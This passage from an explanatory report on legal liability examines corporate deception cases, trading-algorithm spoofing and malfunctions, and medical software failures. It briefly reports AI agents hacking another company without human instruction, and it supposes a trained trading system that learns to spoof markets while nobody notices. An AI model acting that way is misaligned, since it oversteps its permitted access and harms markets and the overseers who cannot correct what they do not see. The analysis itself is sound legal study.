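Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. Cruise could have argued at trial that a company trying to hide the dragging would not have sent the video. Instead, it accepted responsibility in November 2024 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which required a $500,000 fine, a safety compliance programme and annual reports to prosecutors. Prosecutors counted it in Cruise's favour that the employees it had identified as responsible had already left.

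In September 2024, NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million on Cruise, three times the criminal fine, without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive the agency. California probably imposed the heaviest sanction when it suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars three weeks after the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### What Tesla called its software

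Boeing and Cruise misled officials, but a company can also mislead the people who will supervise its product. In July 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Both systems required a driver to watch the road. Tesla replied that it told drivers to stay attentive and that the department had known about the names for years without objecting.

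This was an administrative case about Tesla's licences, and the department had much less to prove than a prosecutor would. California bars carmakers and dealers from advertising with statements that they should know, with reasonable care, are misleading. The department didn't need to show that an employee intended to deceive or that a buyer had relied on the names. The claimants in Miami had no such buyer when they tried to sue Tesla over its statements.

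An administrative judge found against Tesla in late 2025 and proposed suspending its licences for 30 days. The department adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension. Tesla stopped using the name Autopilot to market its cars in California, so in February 2026 the department dropped the threat of suspension. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. New wording is a modest result after three and a half years, but it addresses George McGee's mistake of thinking of Autopilot as a copilot. California also claims that OpenAI misled the public.

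### Whether these cases only punish paperwork

Critics object that such deals treat a fatal failure as a filing error and let the people in charge go free. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, said in *Economic Liberties Slams DOJ’s “Sweetheart Deal” with Boeing* (2025) that the government was letting Boeing "pay its way out of any accountability".

The first half of the objection is weak, because people can't supervise a machine properly if its maker hides how it behaves. The FAA, the airlines and the pilots relied on what Boeing wrote about MCAS, and if O'Connor is right, an accurate training report would have prevented both crashes. NHTSA needed to know about the dragging to judge whether Cruise's other robotaxis were safe.

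Charging companies for false reports also gives them a better incentive than a manslaughter trial does, because a company that reports fully and honestly faces little risk of a deception charge. However, these cases often depend on candid internal messages, and employees who have read about Forkner's chat will probably put less in writing unless regulators also require companies to keep records.

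The complaint that executives escape prosecution is stronger. Federal prosecutors can convict a company based on the state of mind of one fairly junior employee, so they have less need to find out what senior managers knew. In the Boeing case, they charged one technical pilot, who was acquitted, and nobody above him.

The deals are also only as effective as the threat of prosecution behind them. They are common. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* counted 74 corporate settlements, guilty pleas and formal decisions not to prosecute by the Justice Department in 2025, and 104 the year before. Prosecutors found that Boeing had breached its first agreement and then gave it a second. A trial could have led to a conviction and a monitor whom Boeing did not choose, though not to a larger fine, since Boeing had agreed to pay what the department considered the legal maximum.

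The 2025 agreement puts some pressure on individual executives. When it ends, Boeing's chief executive and chief compliance officer must certify in writing that the company has met its compliance obligations. The Justice Department will treat that certificate as a material statement to the government, so an executive who knowingly signs a false one could be personally prosecuted.

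## Trading algorithms: whose intent counts and who pays for a malfunction

Prosecutors built their case against Boeing on messages between two employees. In financial markets, the deceptive act is often an order that software places within milliseconds, with no person acting at the time, so prosecutors have to look for intent in the program's design and in what its owner asked for. Trading software can also do things nobody wanted, such as selling more than a billion dollars' worth of shares. Regulators have responded to such accidents by fining firms for weak controls.

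### Michael Coscia's decoy orders

Spoofing means placing an order to buy or sell while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it. Congress made it a crime in 2010. In the Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), Judge Kenneth Ripple gave the example of a trader who wants to buy corn at $3.00 a bushel when the market price is $3.05. The trader places a small order to buy at $3.00 and then large offers to sell at $3.04, $3.03 and so on. Other traders think there is a glut of corn, so the price falls and the small order goes through. The trader then cancels the large offers.

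Coscia traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In 2011 he commissioned two programs that spoofed in both directions. In one round of copper trading, his software sold five contracts at a price it had pushed up, then pushed the price down with offers to sell 184 contracts and bought five back slightly cheaper. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over about ten weeks, the software placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned him $1.4 million. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

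He argued that his orders were real because anyone could have accepted them, and occasionally someone did. He also argued that cancelling orders can't be a crime in itself, since high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of theirs. The appeal court agreed that cancelling alone wasn't enough, and that prosecutors had to prove he intended to cancel each large order when he placed it. A trader who places a "fill-or-kill" order, which lapses unless someone accepts all of it immediately, lacks that intent because he hopes someone will accept it.

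Much of the proof came from the program's design. It cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, once the small order had gone through, or as soon as someone accepted part of a large order. The last condition is the hardest to explain innocently, because a person who wants to sell does not withdraw the offer when a buyer appears. When the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, asked Coscia why the small orders had no such safeguard, he answered: "That's just how it was programmed." But the programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy".

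The trading records fitted Park's account. The table gives the share of Coscia's orders that other traders accepted on the two exchanges he used.

| Exchange | Small orders | Large orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Intercontinental Exchange | About 52% | 0.5% |

Fewer than 1 percent of Coscia's large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65 percent of other high-frequency traders' large orders. The Seventh Circuit upheld his conviction in August 2017, holding that a jury could infer spoofing from the evidence as a whole, although no single piece proved it. Prosecutors did not have to show what Coscia was thinking at the moment of any particular order, because he had decided in advance what would happen to all of them.

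Individual traders still face prison for spoofing. Appel (2026), in *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison*, reported another such case in June.

### The programmer who was not convicted

Jitesh Thakkar's company, Edge Financial Technologies, wrote software for traders. One customer was Navinder Sarao, a London trader who pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and spoofing. Sarao's trading had allegedly contributed to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes. After the crash, Sarao paid about $24,000 for a program that could keep his large orders at the back of the queue, so that other people's orders would go through first. Prosecutors said he used it for more than 1,000 spoofed trades, which cost other traders and investors about $10 million.

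In 2018 a grand jury indicted Thakkar on one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019) describes the case as the department's first spoofing prosecution of anyone other than a trader.

The conspiracy charge against Thakkar required an agreement to spoof. Sarao, the prosecution's star witness, testified that he and Thakkar had never agreed to spoof the market and that he alone had decided when to place and cancel orders. The judge acquitted Thakkar on that count before the jury began deliberating.

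The other two counts accused Thakkar of helping Sarao spoof. According to Perkins Coie, prosecutors had to prove that Thakkar substantially assisted the spoofing and that he knew, or had reason to know, what the software was for. "Reason to know" is a looser standard than the usual one, which requires a helper to intend the crime to succeed. The most damaging evidence was probably the contract, because Sarao said Thakkar had drafted it and that it recorded Sarao's wish not to have certain orders filled. Sarao was also confident that Thakkar knew enough about trading to work out why. Thakkar answered that he wasn't a trader, had never met Sarao in person and had simply passed the specification to his staff. He also received no share of Sarao's profits.

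The jury deadlocked, with ten of the twelve jurors favouring acquittal, and prosecutors decided not to retry Thakkar (Perkins Coie, *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case*, 2019). The CFTC, which had also sued, agreed in August 2020 to drop its claims against him permanently, while his company accepted an injunction and agreed to pay a total of $72,600 (Rosen, 2020).

Park was arguably in a worse position than Thakkar, because his client, Coscia, had told him outright that the orders were decoys. Yet prosecutors never charged Park, on the grounds that he didn't know Coscia meant to do anything wrong. So a programmer can understand what a program does without knowing that its user will break the law with it. Thakkar had a specification from one customer with one purpose. The developer of a general-purpose AI model usually has no such document, so proving that the developer knew about a particular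 customer's crime would be even harder.

### What the programmer knew in Quoine v. B2C2

A civil case in Singapore depended on a similar question about a programmer's knowledge. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where a company called B2C2 traded using its own software. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make a matching change to the program that placed most of the orders, which left fewer orders on the exchange. Six days later, the distorted prices caused the exchange's software to classify two customers who had borrowed ether as at risk of default, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

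That price came from B2C2, whose software was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who wrote most of the software, had set 10 as the fallback price for when the exchange's order book was nearly empty. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

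In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine argued before the Singapore Court of Appeal that the contracts were invalid because the customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 had known or should have known it. Nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades until they were over, so the majority looked at the programmer. Both sides had used deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input, so the programs could only do what somebody had written them to do. The majority asked whether B2C2's programmer, Boonen, had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such a buyer.

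He had not. Boonen had thought such trades unlikely, had barely considered how they might come about, and mainly wanted to protect his company if something unexpected happened. B2C2 won its contract claim.

The majority also took into account anything the programmer, or the person running the program, learned before the contract was made. Someone who innocently writes a program, later discovers that it is exploiting other people's errors, and leaves it running for that reason can't rely on having been innocent at the start.

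The ruling on knowledge was not strictly necessary. The majority had already held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades, and that was probably enough to defeat Quoine's argument.

Jonathan Mance, a retired British judge sitting on the court, dissented. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Boonen had in effect answered that question when he emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the email helped B2C2, because someone who had planned to exploit such a fault would probably not have reported it.

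Mance's approach gives the fairer result on these facts, because B2C2 gained an enormous windfall from a fault that it recognised at once. The majority's rule is more predictable, and an exchange that wants to cancel absurd trades can reserve the right to do so. Quoine had warned on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that its contract documents did not allow it to cancel these trades.

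### When nobody wrote the behaviour

The Singapore majority relied on the programs being deterministic, but it mattered more that a person had chosen their responses. The court could judge Boonen's state of mind because he had picked the number 10 himself and could explain why. A trained neural network can also be deterministic, giving the same output for the same input every time, although nobody chose any of its responses. If a system had learned to offer that price by trial and error, nobody could have given evidence about why. *Quoine* therefore doesn't settle how to treat learned behaviour. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the Singapore rule, deals with systems that run without human involvement and contrasts them with programs that apply pre-set rules.

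Two parts of the older reasoning carry over. First, instructions still reveal intent. A trader who tells an AI agent to place decoy orders wants the same thing Coscia wanted, even if the agent works out the details. The written instruction might be better evidence than Park's memory of a conversation.

Knowledge gained after a system is designed also counts, so an operator who sees from the records that it is spoofing and lets it continue is in much the same position as someone who designed it to spoof. The Singapore judgment treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge, so a firm that chooses not to look may also be at risk.

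The gap in criminal liability is the period before anyone notices what the system is doing. Suppose a firm trains a system to maximise profit, and the system discovers that large orders followed by quick cancellations move prices in its favour. Its trading records might look just like Coscia's, but nobody would have written cancellation rules, and no programmer could testify about decoys. As with the Law Commission's system that learned to mislead investors, no person at the firm would have had the state of mind the crime requires. The firm would also have little reason to investigate, because the system would be making money.

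Mance's test would be easier to apply to a machine-learning system, since it doesn't depend on what a programmer was thinking. It suits a court deciding whether to undo a contract, but it is much less suitable for punishing someone, because it depends on what a person would have known if they had been watching. Mance noted that where criminal law applies an objective standard of dishonesty, the court first establishes what the defendant actually knew.

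Joseph Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, raised the same problem in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, after OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction in 2026. He asks whether anything can substitute for scienter, the guilty state of mind that securities fraud requires, if no person is behind a financial crime. The closest existing substitute is the duty to keep controls on automated trading, which regulators enforce without proving that anyone meant harm.

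### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest American stockbrokers, handling about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because a technician had not copied new code to one of eight servers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

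Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and never retested the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old activation switch. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers. On the eighth, the switch still started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

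Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9.30. From about 8.01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, 212 customer orders became millions of orders. Senior staff could see a huge position building up, but their monitoring tool showed no limits, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept sending orders. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which then began making the same mistake. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about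 $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares.

Nobody at Knight intended the malfunction, so there was no criminal intent to prove, and prosecutors charged no one. The SEC instead acted under its market access rule, adopted in November 2010. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders before they reach the market if they exceed pre-set financial limits or look like errors. The broker must also review those controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

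Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The SEC also thought that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the accident. It blamed Knight for having no system that turned the 97 emails into warnings, and did not blame the staff who left them unread.

Knight paid $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The SEC found that Knight broke the rules "willfully", but here the word means only that Knight knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule.

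### Citigroup's 711 warnings

At Knight nobody had to approve the orders. At Citigroup's London trading business a person did, and approved them twice.

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in Britain's financial markets, the trader typed the value into the quantity field and created an order for $444 billion. The software responded with a single pop-up listing 711 warnings, but showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled. Most were "soft" blocks, which a trader could override, and the trader overrode all of them. "Hard" blocks, which a trader can't override, stopped $248 billion of the order. A second pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

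An algorithm then began selling the shares in small pieces. Further controls blocked or suspended most of the rest, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges, and one European share index fell just over 4 percent within five minutes. The trader noticed the error and cancelled the order after about 14 minutes, but Citigroup lost $48 million.

Monitoring also failed. The team that normally monitored these trades was on leave and had handed the job to another desk, which did not act on 284 alerts. A separate risk team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts it was meant to show. That team emailed the covering desk about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

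Citigroup could point out that its automatic controls had worked fairly well. They blocked or suspended a total of $418 billion, or 94 percent of the mistaken order. But a hard block on the total size of an order could have stopped all of it. The London desk had no such block, although the equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of large banks, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). The authority considered the failures especially serious because it had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls since 2018. Both fines included a 30 percent discount for settling early.

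The notices treat the trader's mistake as the immediate cause and the failures in Citigroup's controls as the breach. The FCA criticised the firm for never reconsidering a pop-up that let traders dismiss hundreds of warnings unread. Users of AI agents face a similar problem when they must approve a long series of actions. A court that followed the FCA's reasoning would consider who designed the approval step as well as who approved the action.

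### Why malfunctions fall on the firm

An accident like Knight's has many small causes involving different people. One person missed a server, someone else had moved the counter seven years earlier, and the staff who reviewed Knight's controls never considered whether the router might fail. Prosecutors would have had the same difficulty as with Uber, where no single executive's mistake was clearly gross. A duty on the firm avoids this problem because the regulator only has to show that the firm lacked reasonable controls.

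The breach also begins before the accident, so a regulator does not have to prove what caused the harm. The SEC dated Knight's breach from July 2011, more than a year before the losses, and the British regulators dated Citigroup's from April 2018. Liability is not strict, so a firm whose reasonable controls failed would in theory have a defence.

Both firms had already had smaller accidents. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after a desk left test data in a live system. It fixed only that problem. Citigroup lost $2.7 million on a mishandled order in 2018. A firm with a duty to maintain controls should treat each incident as a reason to look for other weaknesses, much as the Paris court thought Air France should have made better use of its pilots' reports.

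The size of the fine depends more on the firm's controls than on the damage. Citigroup lost about a tenth as much as Knight, yet its fines came to nearly $80 million, more than six times Knight's penalty. Knight's fine was small compared with its trading losses, and the risk of such losses already gives firms a strong reason to prevent malfunctions. That incentive disappears when a malfunction makes money, as in the example of a system that learns to spoof. The American rule may still cover that case, because it requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to ensure that they comply with all their regulatory obligations. A broker that never checked a profitable algorithm for spoofing could violate the rule even if nobody there intended to spoof.

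Under this arrangement, a trader who bought at a price that Knight's orders had inflated gets nothing from the penalty, and the people in charge are rarely penalised. Knight's chief executive signed a defective certificate, but the SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error and penalised only the company.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls after finding unintended trading positions, according to *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026).

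It is less clear who has the duty when members of the public use AI agents to trade. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that in June 2026 Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC about agents on retail brokerage platforms, including the "accountability of AI developers". EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that in October CFTC chair Michael Selig asked who is accountable for software that trades cryptocurrency for its users.

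If an agent trades through an American stockbroker, the market access rule already requires the broker to check the agent's orders. But the rule protects the broker, other traders and the financial system, and doesn't stop a customer's agent from making a foolish purchase within the broker's limits. If an agent moves money directly from its user's account or digital wallet, there may be no firm with a duty to check the transfer. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes an AI trading bot that sent $250,000 when it should have sent a small tip, and warns that users are responsible for such errors.

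## Medical software: the clinician as the last check

Medical software usually has someone with a duty to check it, because a clinician has to sign the report, write the prescription or approve the treatment plan, whereas a trading agent may act with nobody under such a duty. American courts have based a product liability rule on the clinician's role. When software and a clinician have together harmed a patient, prosecutors have mostly charged the clinician.

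### The learned intermediary rule

The maker of a prescription drug or medical device must warn the doctor about its dangers, but usually doesn't have to warn the patient. Courts call the doctor a learned intermediary. According to *A New Intermediary*, a guide by the law firm Winston & Strawn, the rule assumes that doctors know enough to weigh the risks, deal directly with patients, and are best placed to pass on the warnings that matter in each case.

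Suppose a program that reads heart scans tends to miss a rare defect, and the maker discloses this in the manual. A doctor relies on the program, tells a patient that his heart is fine, and the patient dies. If the family sues the maker for failing to warn them, they will probably lose, because the maker warned the doctor. But they can use that warning as evidence against the doctor, who relied on the program anyway.

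The rule covers only warnings, so the family could still argue that the design was defective or that the manual was too vague. The rule may also weaken as software takes over more of the decision. According to MedTech Intelligence, a trade publication, it is unlikely to protect the maker of an algorithm that makes the treatment decision itself, or of software sold directly to patients.

A contract can protect the maker in much the same way. In August 2015 Josh Sampson, aged 29, had his heart tested at an Alabama clinic because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic sent the measurements to HeartWise, a company whose software reported that his ultrasound was normal. A nurse practitioner went through the report with him and, according to his mother, told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later of a different congenital heart condition.

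HeartWise's representative testified that no independent doctor reviewed the data before the report went back, because clinical judgment was the clinic's job. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. Each organisation had reason to think the other was providing the expertise.

In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* attributes this to the software licence, which left the clinic responsible for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. But Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* reports that the court revived a fraud claim against the company, because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had reasonably relied on HeartWise's claims about its programme. Its brochure had promised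 to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". A developer whose contract leaves diagnosis to the doctor may lose much of the contract's benefit if it tells patients that the test will find the answer. The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, on procedural grounds.

### When federal law blocks the claim

Some makers have a stronger defence, called preemption. Under a 1976 law, states can't impose safety requirements on medical devices that differ from the federal ones, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the US Supreme Court held that a claim for damages can count as such a requirement. A doctor had inflated a balloon catheter beyond its rated pressure, and it burst in Charles Riegel's artery. Riegel's claims against the maker failed because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter through its most demanding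 review. Patients in that position can still sue a maker for breaking the FDA's rules, but otherwise they can sue only the doctor and the hospital.

Preemption seldom helps the makers of AI devices, because most of those devices reach the market by an easier route, 510(k) clearance. The maker has to show only that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and the Supreme Court held in 1996 that such clearance generally doesn't block claims. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that the TruDi system, which shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head, was cleared this way.

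Two patients who had strokes after operations using TruDi are suing in Texas, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. They allege that AI added to the system in 2021 contributed to their injuries, and one argues that the product was safer without it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* notes that the makers deny any causal connection. Even if their claims aren't preempted, the patients must prove that the software misled the surgeon, and the FDA's incident reports aren't designed to establish causes.

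Some software that advises clinicians never comes before the FDA. Under a 2016 law, it is not a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and are not meant to rely primarily on them. Congress in effect accepted the clinician's check as a substitute for the regulator's. Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability* points out that courts have not traditionally treated pure software as a product, so it is less clear whether patients harmed by these programs can use product liability law. Evans and Pasquale argue in *Product Liability Suits for AI/ML Software* that FDA regulation helps settle the question for the programs it covers, because a regulated device is plainly a product.

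### Three sets of radiation overdoses

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), massively overdosed six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, at least three of whom died. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, traced several of the overdoses to software faults. AECL had left out hardware safety devices used in an earlier model and relied on software instead.

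In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed the wrong treatment mode and quickly corrected it. The software mishandled the correction, and the machine fired a beam far stronger than prescribed. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. Malfunction messages were so common that operators had learned to continue despite them.

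The victims of the Therac-25 accidents sued and settled, and no prosecutor charged anyone. There was never an official investigation, according to Leveson in *Medical Devices*. *Therac-25 software development and design* recounts that in one lawsuit, AECL's employees could not say what education or experience the programmer had, and the case settled before lawyers could question him. The operators would have been hard to prosecute, because the machine gave them false information and they had no other way to measure the dose. AECL's eventual fixes included a circuit that cut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, whether or not the operator noticed a problem.

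The National Oncology Institute in Panama used planning software from an American firm, Multidata Systems International, to calculate how long to irradiate each patient. Staff had to enter each metal block that shielded healthy tissue separately, and the program accepted only a limited number. In August 2000 they began entering several blocks together as a single shape. The program accepted this and, for some shapes, calculated a treatment time about twice as long as it should have been, an error the staff had a way to catch.

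The institute's physicists eventually identified 28 affected patients, according to Borrás's *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* (2006). The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, found in *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) that the overdoses had continued until February 2001 and that the radiotherapy machine had worked properly.

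Panama's health ministry sanctioned 12 employees, and protesters complained that it had condemned the doctors without hearing them, according to AuntMinnie's *Panama health ministry sanctions 12 employees* (2001). In 2004 a court convicted two of the physicists over the deaths. Multidata faced regulatory action instead. *FDA to radiologists* (Dworetzky, 2016) reports that a 2003 consent decree barred the company from making medical devices, and that in 2016 the FDA told hospitals to stop using its products because it had broken the decree.

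The case against the physicists was strong, because a short hand calculation would have exposed the doubled treatment time, and they had months to do one. But the program also accepted data it couldn't process correctly and gave no warning. A Florida jury applying the tests from the Tesla case could easily have found that design defective, since making the program reject the shape would have taken little work. The physicists' mistake was also foreseeable, because people look for ways around inconvenient limits in a program.

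The largest of the three accidents happened at Épinal, in eastern France. About 450 prostate cancer patients received overdoses there between 2001 and 2006, and at least 12 died, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *French court convicts doctors in radiation overdose case* (2013). Staff had calibrated equipment wrongly and left part of the radiation out of their calculations. In a parliamentary question, a member of the French National Assembly also blamed a data-entry error in new planning software, describing the software as awkward to use and poorly explained to staff.

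In 2013 a Paris court convicted two doctors and a physicist of involuntary manslaughter and causing injury. It sentenced the doctors to four years in prison and the physicist to three, and required each of them to serve 18 months. An appeal court upheld the convictions in 2015 but suspended the sentences in full, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

The court also convicted the two doctors of failing to help people in danger. France's nuclear safety authority says hospital staff played down the accident's effects and did not tell the authorities its true nature. Poorly designed software doesn't excuse a doctor for keeping quiet after learning that patients received too much radiation, though it may excuse a wrong entry.

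### RaDonda Vaught and the medicine cabinet

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to get the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient due to have a scan. Vaught couldn't find Versed in the hospital's computerised drug cabinet, so she used the override function, typed "VE" and took the first drug it offered. The cabinet listed drugs by their generic names, and this one was vecuronium, which causes paralysis. Vaught gave it to Murphey, who died.

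Vaught missed other warning signs. Vecuronium is a powder that a nurse must mix with liquid, whereas Versed comes as a liquid, and the cap on the vecuronium vial warned that it held a paralysing agent. Prosecutors charged her with reckless homicide, but in March 2022 the jury convicted her of the lesser crime of criminally negligent homicide and of gross neglect of an impaired adult.

RaDonda Vaught had faced up to eight years in prison, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RaDonda Vaught gets 3 years probation for fatal medication error*. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation, after which the court could dismiss the conviction. KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error* reported that hundreds of protesters, many of them nurses, cheered outside the courthouse. Vaught also lost her nursing licence, and The Philadelphia Inquirer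 reports that she now gives talks on hospital safety and automation.

Vanderbilt settled with Murphey's family out of court and faced no criminal charge. It had not reported the error to the state as it should have, and federal inspectors learned of it the following year from an anonymous tip. Vaught told the state nursing board that nurses used the override every day and couldn't even get a bag of fluids without it. At her trial, a state investigator testified that the hospital bore a heavy share of the responsibility.

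The override resembles Citigroup's pop-up of 711 warnings. Regulators in that case fined the bank and not the trader, but Tennessee prosecutors charged only the nurse. They had some reason to, because Vaught's worst mistake was failing to read the vial after the override, and the cabinet's settings don't explain that. But prosecuting her alone did nothing about a safety device that staff routinely bypassed, so the complaint about moral crumple zones is at least as strong here as it was in Tempe.

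### Practice Fusion and the paid alert

Prosecutors have charged a maker of medical software, but the charges were for taking bribes. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, sold software that stored doctors' patient records and displayed alerts suggesting what to do next. According to the law firm Covington (2020), the company asked for and received nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer to create an alert that would prompt doctors to prescribe the manufacturer's extended-release opioids. *Practice Fusion to pay $145M settlement, resolves kickback allegations* (Becker's Hospital Review) noted that drug companies helped choose the criteria that triggered the alerts, and that the alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards.

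In January 2020 the company admitted taking kickbacks and agreed to pay $145 million, including more than $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Covington describes the case as the department's first criminal action against a vendor of health-record software. Healthcare Dive reported that the deferred prosecution agreement also required the company to publish documents about its conduct and to have an independent organisation approve any sponsored alert.

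American law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully take payment for steering business that federal health programmes will pay for. The crime is complete once the payment is made for that purpose, so prosecutors didn't have to find a patient who had become addicted, or prove that any doctor would otherwise have prescribed something else. The doctors' independent judgment was no defence, because the manufacturer had paid to influence it. Much of the evidence came from the company's own sales pitch, which told drug companies how much extra revenue the alerts would bring.

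If an engineer had written the same alert in good faith after misreading a medical guideline, it would almost certainly not have been a crime. Injured patients would have had to claim that the design was defective, and the company would have replied that a doctor signed every prescription. Multidata's software probably did more direct physical harm than any single alert, but nobody at Multidata wanted patients to receive double doses. Prosecutors could convict only when someone had intended the software to do the wrong thing, as with the trader Michael Coscia and his decoy orders.

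### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

Experts say there are still few precedents on malpractice and clinical AI (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). Most malpractice claims settle privately and the rest take years, so researchers have asked members of the public about hypothetical cases.

A team from Brown University and other institutions gave 1,334 people one of two stories about a radiologist whom a patient or family was suing. In the first, which 652 people read, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the second, which went to the other 682, a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what the AI had found and what jurors learned about its error rates. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided against the radiologist, as listed in AuntMinnie's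 *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and is wrong in 1% of the scans it clears | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who overruled a correct alert fared much worse than one who had worked without AI. A radiologist who agreed with a mistaken all-clear had no clear advantage over one without AI, since the small differences in the second row could be due to chance.

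Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, suspects that people often think of AI as "magic" that gets everything right, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The jurors may also have been reasoning fairly sensibly, since somebody who carries on after an alert is usually more to blame than somebody who never had a warning. An alert that is wrong half the time is a weaker warning, which would explain why the error rate helped the radiologist in the brain bleed case, though it helped much less in the cancer case.

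A 2026 follow-up supports this reading. Its 282 participants all read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the alert, nearly 75 percent thought the duty of care had not been met. When the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result, 53 percent did, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. That is close to the result with no AI. But a hospital that makes its radiologists read every scan twice loses much of the time AI might have saved.

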